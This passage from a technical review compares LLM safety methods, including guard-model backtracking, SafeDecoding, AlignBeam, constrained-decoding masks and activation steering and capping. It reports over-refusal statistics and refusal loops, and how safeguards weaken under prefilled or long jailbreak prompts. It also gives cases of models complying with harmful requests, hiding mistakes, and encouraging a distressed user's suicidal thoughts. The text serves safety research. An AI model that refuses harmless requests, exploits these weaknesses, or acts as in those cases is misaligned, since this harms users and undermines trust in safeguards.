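| Going back, then sampling again normally | 10.06% | 58.34 |
| Going back, then contrastive decoding (α = 1) | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| Going back, then a fixed apology phrase | 6.09% | 55.24 |
| Going back, then introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 |

Backtracking removes the harmful words from the context but leaves the request and the earlier part of the answer, which may be why resampling helped so little. Inserting the fixed phrase "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized" achieved most of introspection's safety gain without any self-criticism, so a few forced words can redirect an answer in the middle as well as at the start.

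With 40 or fewer tokens held back, allowing more attempts stopped lowering the rate of harmful output at about 4.5%. Holding back more tokens lowered it to about 1%, but users waited longer and quality gradually fell. Deleting more tokens probably works better because it removes more of the text that was leading towards harm.

The quality scores average over all answers, including many that the guard model never interrupted, so the score of 49.63 probably understates the damage contrastive decoding did to the interrupted ones. The safety figures probably overstate safety, because the same classifier triggered the rewriting and scored the results. An unsafe answer that it misclassified would count as safe both times. If all five attempts fail, the system continues anyway, so the method doesn't guarantee a safe answer.

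### Refusals that don't end

In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (February 2026), Shen, Lv and colleagues described a failure they call over-alignment. When logits were manipulated or safety text was added to the prompt, models produced repetitive text or the same refusal in slightly different words. This happened both with requests that didn't clearly break any rule and with dangerous ones, where the model should have refused clearly and stopped.

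In their example, Vicuna-7B was run with the method of Wang and colleagues, which mixes in a small safer model. An attacker asked for help seriously harming someone. The model agreed, began a numbered list, broke off mid-sentence with "I cannot fulfill your request", and repeated its apology about twenty times. This would count as a success on an ordinary safety score, since the model gave no instructions.

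Shen and colleagues offer two connected explanations for why a model gets stuck in a loop of safe but useless text after logit changes. The changes concentrate probability on a few common refusal words, and they also disturb the balance between continuing the answer and choosing the token that ends it.

The arithmetic makes the second part plausible. Suppose that after a complete refusal, the original model gives the end token a probability of 0.5 and the safer model gives it 0.02. With the earlier SafeDecoding formula and α = 0.8, the end token's new score is 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.02 − 0.5), or about 0.12. If the program always picks the highest-scoring token, as Wang and colleagues' did, the answer continues whenever another token scores above 0.12. For Vicuna, they set α to 2 in the mode that prioritises safety, which would make the score negative and prevent the answer from ending there.

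But Shen and colleagues don't report the end token's probability or count how often the loops occur. The text itself could also cause the loop, since repetition in the context encourages more repetition. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) provide some evidence for this. They stop mixing after the first few tokens, but still had to cut answers short after a refusal, because base models haven't learned what should follow one and tend to make things up. The mixing had already ended by then, so it couldn't have been changing the end token's probability.

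A replay like Vitenko's could separate the two causes. Researchers could take the looping text, switch off the mixing, and see whether the original model ends the answer. If it does, the logit changes are keeping the loop going; otherwise, the repeated words are enough to sustain it.

As a remedy, Shen and colleagues use a rule that looks for refusal phrases, then allows at most 128 more tokens and tries to end on a complete sentence. They report that it makes refusals more readable without changing how often the model refuses. The rule also stops the answer at emoji, long runs of spaces and abnormal characters, which suggests that the model's output sometimes degenerated into these too.

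### How often do harmless requests get refused?

To limit over-refusal, *SafeDecoding* (2024) applies its formula only to the first few tokens, because applying it at every step could make answers "overly conservative". In later comparisons, over-refusal still increased in some models.

Wang and colleagues measured false refusals in Llama-2-7B with XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. SafeDecoding raised the false refusal rate from 20.0% to 28.4% when a language model classified the answers, and from 26.8% to 65.6% when a program searched for refusal phrases. The gap between 28.4% and 65.6% suggests that many answers contained a refusal phrase because of the forced opening but went on to help the user anyway.

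Shen and colleagues scored only harmless requests on another set, FalseReject. With SafeDecoding, the share that received a useful answer fell from 79.2% to 49.9% in Vicuna-7B and from 60.0% to 49.9% in Qwen3-8B. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose from 22.0% to 29.7%, so a developer can't assume that the effect on one model will carry over to another.

AlignBeam, a method by Chawla and colleagues, uses a safer model from a different family to make the original model refuse harmful requests. The two models may divide text into different tokens, so AlignBeam converts the safer model's 50 most probable tokens into text and finds the matching tokens in the original model's vocabulary. It then averages the two models' probabilities for the first six tokens. The original model finishes three candidate answers without the safer model, and a small judge model picks the safest. On Llama-3.1-8B, a base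 model, this raised the refusal rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 17.5% to 94.4%.

Refusals on XSTest also rose, from 5.6% to 40.0%. This total doesn't show how much over-refusal increased, because it combines refusals of the test's 200 harmful prompts with refusals of its 250 harmless ones. A perfect model would refuse 44% of the prompts. The total also varies between runs, and was 24.4% in another experiment that lists the same settings.

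OR-Bench-Hard contains only harmless requests, so it is a clearer measure of unnecessary refusals. Refusals there rose from 11.0% to 22.3%, a smaller increase than the XSTest figures suggest. The increase also depends on the safer model. Qwen2.5-7B, used as the base model, refused 62.8% of OR-Bench-Hard requests when borrowing from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.1% when borrowing from a 7-billion-parameter one.

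Chawla and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but they measured this on other models and with gentler settings. They used a single candidate answer, no judge model, and a more permissive prompt for the safer model. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 77.0% to 76.6% in DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, which is good evidence that these settings do little harm. A medical model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 13.1% to 12.7%, but this is weak evidence because random guessing would score higher. Neither result shows how the settings that doubled over-refusal affect accuracy.

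### Is a brief intervention enough?

In theory, the advantage of stopping the mixing early is that the KL divergence then stops growing, however long the answer gets, because the original model generates every later token with its own probabilities. The forced words remain in the context, but no more are added.

Chawla and colleagues varied the number of mixed tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, giving the safer model more weight than in their main tests:

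| Mixed tokens | Harmful requests refused | OR-Bench-Hard (all harmless) refused | XSTest (mixed) refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 16.6% | 11.0% | 5.6% |
| 0 (choice among three openings only) | 27.2% | 14.7% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 89.1% | 22.7% | 40.7% |
| 6 | 90.4% | 22.8% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 23.2% | 40.0% |
| 20 | 93.0% | 32.4% | 42.7% |

Mixing three tokens gave about 95% of the safety gain from mixing 20, with a little over half of the increase in over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard. Going from 10 tokens to 20 added almost no safety but much more over-refusal. Still, most of the over-refusal from a brief intervention appears within the same three tokens as the safety gain. The start of an answer determines whether the model refuses, and shortening the intervention doesn't make the model better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones.

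*CARE* compares text quality more directly. Hu and colleagues tested a version that goes back once and then applies contrastive decoding to the rest of the answer. At α = 1, it scored 45.41 for quality, compared with 49.63 when the intervention covered only the replaced sections. At α = 0.5 or below, the two versions differed by less than one point. Stopping the intervention early seems to matter mainly when it is strong.

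Changing the logits of only the first few tokens can still reduce a model's ability. On school mathematics, Wang and colleagues found that SafeDecoding, applied only to the opening tokens, reduced Vicuna-7B's score from 24.6 to 15.5. The two Llama 2 models they tested lost at most 1.3 points. These scores measure word overlap with a reference solution, so part of Vicuna's drop could reflect a change of style. Shen and colleagues checked the final answers and found that accuracy fell from 21.5% to 10.5% for Vicuna and from 81.5% to 68.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, they describe SafeDecoding as correcting every token, so it's unclear how brief the intervention was in their tests.

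Some models also return to the harmful answer once the mixing stops. With six mixed tokens, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct opened with a refusal and then did what the user had asked. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, which didn't cover what should follow a refusal. Mixing 20 tokens made the problem much rarer but didn't eliminate it. A program that only searches for refusal phrases would count these answers as safe.

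Attacks that spread the harmful request over a long prompt are another weak point. On WildJailbreak, a collection of such prompts, AlignBeam raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate only from 13.3% to 19.7%. With the safety-trained version of the model, it lowered the share of answers that a judge model rated safe from 62.2% to 52.0%. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the mixing disrupted the stronger model's reasoning about these prompts.

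A brief intervention also has little effect if the answer has already started badly. When an attacker supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B completed it in 34.2% of cases without a defence and 34.5% with SafeDecoding. With Wang and colleagues' method, the rate was 5.8%. That method acts throughout the answer, but it also uses a small model trained to break off harmful answers, so either difference could explain the improvement. A better small model can be enough for some models but do little for others. When Shen and colleagues used small models trained this way in SafeDecoding, the rate in the same kind of attack fell from 46.1% to 7.3% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 67.3% to 58.5% in Vicuna-7B.

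## Why does constrained decoding distort a model's choices, and when does length make it worse?

A mask guarantees that no forbidden output appears, but it also changes the relative frequencies of the permitted ones. The model can end up writing something permitted that it would almost never have chosen without the mask. This happens because the mask depends only on whether a text can still satisfy the rule, not on how likely the model is to satisfy it.

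### What the mask should produce

The natural target is the model's own distribution restricted to the permitted outputs. If P(x) is the model's probability for a whole text x, and P(S) is the total probability of all permitted texts, then each permitted text should have the probability

target(x) = P(x) / P(S)

A program could sample from this target by letting the model write whole texts and throwing away the forbidden ones. The allowed texts would keep their relative probabilities. But this takes too long when the model rarely satisfies the rule by itself.

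Masking rescales at every step instead. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the tokens that the rule still permits at step t. Dividing by Zₜ each time gives

masked(x) = P(x) / (Z₁·Z₂·…·Zₙ)

The target divides the probability of every permitted text by the same number, while the mask divides it by a product that depends on the text's path. That product is smallest for texts that passed through steps where the rule forbade the tokens holding most of the model's probability, so those texts' probabilities rise by the largest factor.

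Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate this with strings of five binary digits, an example adapted from Park and colleagues (2024). The only permitted strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the model gives both digits equal probability at every step, each of these 17 strings should have a probability of 1/17. But the mask allows either digit at the start, so the model picks 0 half the time. It then has to write four more 0s, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2 and the other 16 strings get 1/32 each.

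For strings of length n, the all-zero string should have a probability of 1/(2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1), but masking still gives it 1/2. That is 8.5 times the correct probability at length 5 and about 262,000 times at length 20. The total-variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, grows far less, from 0.44 at length 5 to just under 0.5 at length 20.

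### The chance of finishing acceptably

To reach the target one token at a time, a program would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely, would complete the text acceptably. Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality. In the binary example, it is 1/16 after a first 0, because the model would have to pick 0 four more times. After a first 1, it is 1, because any continuation is acceptable. The two openings therefore have weights of 1/2 × 1/16 and 1/2 × 1, a ratio of 1 to 16, which gives 00000 its correct probability of 1/17.

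*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same failure in ordinary code. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, wants to compute the rank of a matrix. The model assigns a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer has, 19.21% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and only 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which computes something else. Masking raises `matrix_power` to 57.70% and the correct function only to 20.12%. If `matrix_rank` were the only name ruled out, the target would give the correct function about 45% and `matrix_power` about 0.5%.

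The distortion starts with the token "matrix", which the mask allows because several valid names begin with it. The model picks it 60% of the time, almost entirely because `matrix_rank` is likely. Once the model has written "matrix_", the mask removes "rank", which held 99.59% of the probability, and the model has to complete the name with something to which it had given almost no probability.

Computing the missing quantity exactly requires summing the probabilities of all acceptable continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* that for some rules even finding a single permitted text is NP-hard, although checking a finished text is easy. In their construction, each binary digit in the text determines whether a particular weight is included, and the included weights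 must add up to a given total. Practical methods therefore have to estimate the missing quantity or do without it.

### How large can the distortion get?

Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, relate the distortion to f, the total probability that the model gives to forbidden outputs. They proved that for any f there is a model and a set of permitted outputs for which

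KL(target‖masked) ≥ order of ln(1 / (1 − f))

The proof uses outputs of two tokens. Suppose the model writes AA or AB 10% of the time and BB nearly 90% of the time, and almost never writes BA. The rule forbids only BB. The mask lets the model start with B, because BA is still possible, and then forces it to write A. BA now appears about 90% of the time, and the divergence is about ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

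The theorem shows only that such a case exists for each f, although Ye and colleagues call the bias universal. A high f doesn't always cause distortion. Suppose a model picks a, b or c with equal probability, and the rule forbids c. In a string of 20 letters, the model would break the rule 99.97% of the time, yet masking reproduces the target exactly. The mask leaves two thirds of the probability at every step on every path, so it divides the probability of every permitted string by the same number. The same is true of the earlier rule that removed 1% of the probability at every step.

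The distortion also has an upper limit. Masking never lowers the probability of a permitted text, since it divides by numbers no greater than 1. The permitted texts therefore keep at least the 1 − f that they had originally, and masking can only misplace the remaining f. If a model would break a rule in 1% of its answers to a request, masking misplaces at most 1% of the probability. (This assumes that the mask never leads the model into a text it can't finish.)

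Length can raise this limit. If each token has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, a 10-token answer breaks it about 1% of the time and a 500-token answer about 39% of the time. The actual distortion depends on how much the permitted share varies between paths, and it can shrink as texts get longer. Botta and colleagues use the example of random binary strings that must contain at least one 0. The mask acts only when every digit before the last is a 1, and it then forces a 0. At length 5, the string 11110 therefore gets a probability of 1/16 instead of 1/31, which misplaces about 3% of the probability. At length 20, the misplaced share is about one in a million.

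Masking thus distorts a model's choices more as the output gets longer if early choices commit the model to paths that mostly end in forbidden text and the mask blocks that text only later.

A length limit causes a further problem, because a mask may allow text that can't be completed within the limit. A model writing JSON could keep opening braces and run out of tokens before closing them. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* reports that 4.7% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's JSON function calls broke the required format in one masked setting. A mask that also counted the remaining tokens eliminated these failures. Generation with this mask took 1.10 times as long as without constraints, compared with 1.08 times for the ordinary mask.

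### When a learned score guides the model

A mask gives each partial text a crude score of 1 if an acceptable ending exists and 0 if none does. Developers can instead train a program to estimate the chance of an acceptable ending, by letting the model complete many partial texts and recording which completions are acceptable. At each step, the system picks a token with a chance proportional to the model's probability for that token times the score of the text with the token added. An exact score would reproduce the target, but a learned one has errors.

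Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show how small errors can add up. They use the model that writes a, b or c with equal probability and the rule that forbids c. With h of H letters written and no c so far, the true chance of success is (2/3)^(H−h). Their learned score is correct unless the latest letter is a, in which case it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. The system then picks a with a probability of

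(1 + ε) / (2 + ε)

instead of 1/2. For ε = 0.1, this is 52.4%. In 100 letters, the average number of a's rises from 50 to 52.4, which is small compared with the usual spread of about 5. In 10,000 letters, it rises from 5,000 to 5,238, and the spread is only about 50. The excess grows in proportion to H and the spread in proportion to √H, so the total-variation distance from the target is at least of order

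min(ε√H, 1)

With ε = 0.1, the distance is about 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000. The bias at each step stays the same, so the error accumulates but does not compound in the sense used in imitation-learning theory. Every output still obeys the rule. How much the error matters depends on what the score favours. A slight excess of one synonym would be harmless, but a slight preference for reassuring statements could change the message of a long answer.

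In another of their examples, the score is correct but arrives one token late. It then gives every possible next token the same value, so the model chooses as it would without guidance. A safety classifier that detected a harmful phrase only after the following word would have this weakness.

Rohatgi and colleagues also give a condition under which errors don't grow with length. The score must be consistent, meaning that the score of a partial text equals the average score after one more token, weighted by the model's probabilities:

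V(text) = Σ P(next | text)·V(text + next)

Each step multiplies a text's probability by the new score and divides it by this average. If the score is consistent, meaning that the average always equals the previous score, the scores in the middle cancel. The whole text's probability is then P(x) times its final score, divided by the score at the start, so only errors in the first and last scores affect it. The score in the letter example is not consistent, because the average does not depend on whether the latest letter was an a. Ordinary regression does not guarantee consistent scores, although some other designs do.

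### Going back at random

Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB that can also delete tokens. It treats all partial texts as a tree, in which each text branches into the texts one token longer, and walks through it at random. From any unfinished text, it can add a token or delete the last one, with these weights:

- adding a token: the model's probability for that token × the score of the longer text
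- deleting the last token: the score of the current text

The walk also has a 50% chance of staying where it is at every step, which makes it easier to analyse. The method generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced in 1989.

This works because adding a token and deleting it again have the same weight once each move's weight is multiplied by the model's probability of the text it starts from. That shared weight is the probability of the longer text times its score. In a random walk with symmetric weights like these, the long-run share of time spent at each point is proportional to the total weight of the moves that connect it to others. A finished text x has only one such move, the deletion of its last token, so its share is proportional to P(x) times its final score. If the final score is exactly 1 for permitted texts and 0 for forbidden ones, the finished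 texts follow the target. Mistaken scores for unfinished texts only change how long the walk takes.

The binary strings show this even with the mask's crude score. After a first 0, deleting it has a weight of 1 and adding another 0 has a weight of 1/2, so two-thirds of the walk's moves from there are deletions. After a first 1, either digit may follow, so adding a digit has a total weight of 1 and only half the moves are deletions. In the long run, the walk visits all 17 finished strings equally often.

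If every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth and the final check is exact, a walk of order H²·(1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, brings the finished texts as close to the target as desired, where H is the length in tokens. The walk may stop at an unfinished text and have to be restarted, which raises the total to order H³. For a 500-token answer, H² is 250,000, while ordinary generation takes 500 steps. The crude mask score doesn't always meet the accuracy condition. For the binary strings, its score after a first 0 is too high by a factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹, which makes the bound on the number of steps impractically large.

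Rohatgi and colleagues proved a weaker result for scores that are accurate only on average. The algorithm still gives most of the target's texts a reasonable probability, but it may need on the order of H⁵ steps.

Their experiments used a faster version that stops at the first finished text, which they note can bias the results. On the three-letter task, with a score learned from data, VGB stayed closer to the target than guidance without backtracking, and its advantage grew with length. They also had Qwen-2.5-0.5B write tests for a small Python function. VGB's outputs matched the correct distribution of lengths better, with an average error of 70 compared with 92, but did no better on the types of object they contained or on variety.

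In the test most like a banned-word rule, the same model generated 32-token English sentences without the letter "e". The researchers used the mask and a guess at how often the model would break the rule, rather than a trained score. The guess controlled how readily VGB backtracked. Across a wide range of guesses, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from ordinary masking, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probability. Masking therefore makes text worse under a rule that excludes many common words, at least in a very small model.

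### Erasing an awkward opening

Botta and colleagues directly tested whether deleting text helps a model recover. They trained a small six-layer transformer on strings of 32 brackets and gave it openings with many brackets of a type that was rare in training. They then collected valid partial strings that the model had followed with a mistake.

| Tokens erased before continuing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
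| 0 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.790 |

Removing only the last token hardly helped, so the problem came from a longer stretch of unusual text. This supports the idea that a text can obey every rule and still be off-distribution enough to cause errors. But the openings filled 25 to 31 of the 32 positions, so erasing eight tokens always removed part of the opening. A deployed system can delete its own words but not the user's request, so it might recover less.

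They also trained a simple classifier to decide when to go back. On 10,000 new unusual openings, it reduced errors from 462 to 200 with ordinary sampling, and from 240 to 179 when the model was limited to its more probable tokens. With CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter code model, the share of requested test cases that were correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. Going back at arbitrary moments gave 66.3%, which suggests the timing matters, although the uncertainty in these figures is several points.

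This method is designed to produce one valid answer, not to preserve the model's distribution. After each deletion, it rewrites the erased part with the model's most probable tokens, which steers the text back towards text to which the model assigns high probability. The rollback in *CARE* has a similar purpose.

AdapTrack backtracks to preserve the model's distribution. When "matrix_rank" turns out to be unavailable, it recalculates the probability of starting with "matrix", which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It therefore keeps that opening less than 1% of the time and otherwise switches to another. Li and colleagues report that AdapTrack improved on ordinary masking by up to 39% when completing function names in real code, but by at most 8% on general programming tests.

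### Correcting the mask in advance

Going back adds time to every answer. SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, instead estimates beforehand the chance that a token will lead to a valid output. For each grammar, the model writes 1,000 outputs without constraints, and a program records which are valid. A small model then learns to predict validity from the next token and the state of the parser, the program that tracks the text's position in the grammar. During generation, SHIM multiplies each permitted token's probability by this prediction.

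Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral-7B-Instruct on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The simpler of their two full versions reduced the average KL divergence from the target to 0.038, from 0.165, and did better than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It took 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for masking, probably because its outputs were shorter. An earlier correction method that learns during generation took 16.62 seconds. SHIM's preparation requires 1,000 sample outputs, which would take about an hour to generate one at a time but can be generated in parallel, and up to five minutes of training. On four database queries, SHIM was slower than masking, at 4.78 seconds compared with 3.86, and for one query the output distribution moved further from the target.

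These divergences probably miss the worst distortions, because the researchers compared probabilities only among valid outputs that the unconstrained model had produced in 1,000 attempts. In Ye and colleagues' example, those outputs would be AA and AB. Masking keeps these two equally likely, so the measured divergence would be zero even though BA made up 90% of the masked outputs.

Getting closer to the target doesn't always improve the answers much. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* uses a simpler statistical model to estimate which continuations will succeed. It develops several partial texts in parallel and keeps the more promising ones. Generation takes 3.1 to 10.2 times as long as it does without constraints. With 16 texts, the method's accuracy on JSON function calls was 71.6%, compared with 69.7% for masking with the same number. On database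 queries, it scored 69.1% with eight texts, compared with 67.2% for masking, but with only one text it scored 56.2% and masking scored 59.8%.

Ye and colleagues found larger gains when a model had to name an item from a list of millions. They generate a text with the mask and accept it with probability Z₁·Z₂·…·Zₙ, which exactly cancels the distortion. If the text is rejected, they generate another, up to a set limit. In searches for encyclopedia entries with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the relevance score rose from 0.640 with masking alone (one attempt) to 0.735 with up to four attempts, which took nearly four times as long.

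### What carries over to safety rules

Most of these experiments concern syntax, code or retrieval, and none tested a rule against harmful content. Ye and colleagues mention safety standards as a use for constrained decoding, but they tested it only on retrieval tasks. The formulas apply to any rule, though, so they can show what a safety mask would do in a given case.

Suppose a jailbroken model starts to comply with a harmful request 98% of the time and refuses the other 2%. A developer bans a list of dangerous words, which 97% of the compliant answers would contain. Without the ban, the model would comply while avoiding those words 2.94% of the time. The target distribution, which keeps only answers without banned words, is therefore about 60% compliant answers and 40% refusals. A mask doesn't affect the opening, where no banned word appears, so the model still starts to comply 98% of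 the time and then has to work around the list. Correcting this distortion would raise refusals from 2% to about 40%, improving both safety and quality. But most answers would still be harmful, because the ban allows harmful answers that avoid the listed words.

The correction also takes a lot of computation in such cases. Accepting and rejecting masked texts takes 1/(1 − f) attempts on average, or about 20 here, and more if the model is even less likely to satisfy the rule. SHIM would have few successful examples to learn from. On harmless requests that rarely call for a banned word, f is small, so ordinary masking causes little distortion and hardly needs correcting.

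A list of banned names could fail in the same way as the PyTorch example. If a model has written the first part of a forbidden drug's name, a mask may force it to finish with the name of a different drug. The sentence would pass the filter but still give a patient the wrong information. Going back to the start of the name would avoid this, as would checking whole words before showing them.

Rules about meaning are harder to enforce than rules about syntax. A parser can detect exactly when a program has become invalid, but almost any harmful passage could still end in a refusal or a warning, so a mask that blocks tokens only when no acceptable ending remains would rarely block anything. A learned safety score could intervene earlier, but it would also have to score the finished text, and VGB's exact guarantee holds only if that final score is correct. If it isn't, the walk favours whatever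 text the classifier scores as safe, including harmful answers that an attacker has made look safe.

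## Which methods limit the damage, and at what cost?

Much of the damage in the experiments so far came from making the same change at every token, even when the model wasn't about to write anything harmful. Some methods improve the change itself. SPLIT trains the vector, and Li and Kasneci remove a learned direction from it. Other methods control when the change applies and how strong it is, by steering only the tokens that seem to need it, keeping activations within their usual range, or limiting how many good answers they disturb.

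### Steering only where it seems necessary

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, added a gate, called DSAS, to existing steering methods. The gate is a simple classifier at each steered layer, which learns to tell toxic sentences from neutral ones by their activations. It gives each token a number g between 0 and 1, and the new activation is

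h' = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h)

where T(h) is the activation that ordinary steering would produce. A token with g = 0.02 receives 2% of the usual change. The classifier learned from only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences.

The researchers tested the gate on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by no more than 3%. An ordinary steering vector reduced Qwen2.5-7B's toxicity score from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding the gate reduced it to 9.8%. In both cases, MMLU accuracy fell from 74.2% to 73.0%. Perplexity and MMLU accuracy are the kind of measures that failed to detect damage to written answers in Raj's experiments.

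In one demonstration, researchers steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic content. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the model produced text about programming under ordinary steering but continued the story under gated steering at twice the strength. On a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, one gated continuation avoided the fruit but became garbled, with the monkey living in a text file. A gate can prevent steering from affecting unrelated text, but the text that is steered may still become garbled.

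Niklas Herbster and colleagues compared selective and uniform steering in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B to hide a mistake, such as a security flaw missed in a code review, and then steered them towards honesty. A classifier built from 50 scenarios supplied the steering direction and a boundary m between honest and dishonest activations. Their two selective methods change a token only if its component along that direction, ρ, is below m:

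target method: ρ' = s

mirror method: ρ' = ρ + 2α·(m − ρ)

Here s is a fixed value within the honest range, and α sets the strength. Suppose m = 0, s = 5 and α = 1. The target method moves tokens at −4 and −0.5 both to 5, while the mirror method moves them to 4 and 0.5. Both methods leave a token at 4 unchanged, whereas uniform steering with a shift of 8 would move it to 12.

All three methods brought Llama's honesty score back to between 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence at 87 to 89. The coherence scores are similar partly because the researchers only considered settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. On MASK, a test of whether models lie about facts they know, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method, 77.1% with uniform steering, and 75.5% with the mirror method, so selective steering wasn't consistently more effective than uniform steering.

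The methods differed more in their effect on ability. On AlpacaEval, a judge model compares steered answers with the same model's unsteered ones, so 50% would mean no loss. When steered towards honesty, Llama won about 42% of comparisons under the mirror method but only about 9% under either uniform steering or the target method. Herbster and colleagues explain that many of Llama's activations on ordinary tasks lie near or below the honesty boundary, so the target method moved them a long way unnecessarily. The mirror method barely moves a token just below the boundary, so a badly placed boundary does less harm. The target method preserved ability in Qwen, and in both models when steering towards compassion.

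Selective steering also did less damage in multi-turn conversations. Over five turns about concealed mistakes, Llama repeated itself most with uniform steering. With the mirror method, it repeated itself about as little as an honest model without steering. Over ten turns with a distressed user, coherence declined only with uniform steering. This fits the decline that Xenos and colleagues saw when they steered every token. The tests did not cover refusal or sycophancy.

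A gate can also depend on whether the steering vector suits the prompt. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes one that compares the prompt's activation with those of a set of reference prompts. Steering weakens as the prompt becomes more unusual, and stops if the prompt is more unusual than every reference. This avoids using a vector far from the data it came from, but it could be a poor rule for safety vectors, because a strangely worded jailbreak might switch the protection off.

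### Keeping activations within their usual range

Activation capping limits how far activations can move in one direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed it to keep chat models in their usual role as a helpful assistant. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and answer 240 questions under each of five prompts per character. They averaged the activations for each character, kept the characters that the model had fully played, and calculated

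Assistant Axis = (mean activation as the ordinary assistant) − (mean activation across the characters)

Capping then changes an activation h to

h' = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest component allowed along it. If τ = 10, an activation with a component of 12 stays as it is, while one with a component of 7 gains 3v and ends at 10.

To set τ, the researchers recorded the components in a large collection of answers, some in character and some not, and tried four percentiles as the limit. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so if those answers are spread evenly around that average, roughly half of them fall below τ and capping pushes them too. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls capping a "light-touch intervention", but that description fits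 only if most of these pushes are small.

Capping had to act on several layers at once to be useful. The best settings applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, at every token. On 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% ("roughly 50%" in Anthropic's own summary). The models' overall performance did not drop on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

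Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. A 60% reduction would still leave success rates of 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the settings partly by their results on these jailbreaks and ability tests, so the settings may do worse on new ones, as Raj's steering settings did.

Unlike most steering, capping can correct a problem that arises without any intervention. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. Activations stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI consciousness. In one case, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Llama responded to the signs of distress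 by suggesting contact with other people.

This drift takes the model away from the role in which it learned to behave safely, though not necessarily outside its activation manifold, since pretraining includes plenty of text by and about mystics and ghosts. The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but hardly predicted the change since the previous answer (0.10). The model's position therefore seems to depend more on the latest message than on its own earlier position, which doesn't look like a typical compounding error, although the user's messages partly respond to what the model wrote.

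The axis measures distance from the assistant role, which is only loosely related to harm. Playing an angel and playing a demon took the model about equally far from the assistant end, but the model was more likely to help with harmful requests when playing the demon. Capping might therefore make harmless fiction duller, and the ability tests wouldn't show this. The researchers didn't test models trained to reason before answering or any developer's most advanced models.

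*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) limits movement in several directions at once. The method collects activations from prompts on which the model already behaves as desired, and keeps only the main directions of variation, which account for about 40% of the total variation. It then measures how far a new activation is from the centre of this group using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in a direction where activations normally vary little. It uses the greatest steering strength that keeps the activation within the distance that contains 95% of the group.

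Suppose the permitted region is a circle of radius 5 around (0, 0), and the steering vector is (1, 0). In-Distribution Steering moves an activation at (−10, 3) with a strength of 14, which takes it to (4, 3), on the far edge of the circle. No strength can bring an activation at (−10, 6) inside, so the method uses 10 and stops at the nearest point it can reach, (0, 6). The method can therefore leave an activation outside the permitted region. When it can reach the region, it moves the activation to the far edge, where an activation is more unusual than about 95% of the examples.

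Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Across three tasks with written answers, it corrected an average of 64% of the answers in which Llama-3.1-8B had not shown the target behaviour, compared with 33% and 36% for fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5. The text was slightly less natural, with a perplexity of 4.60, compared with 4.13 and 4.48 for the fixed strengths. MERA, an earlier method that adapts the strength but doesn't limit the distance, had a perplexity of 11.93 and no benefit on average, so adapting the strength to the input isn't enough if the result can still be extreme.

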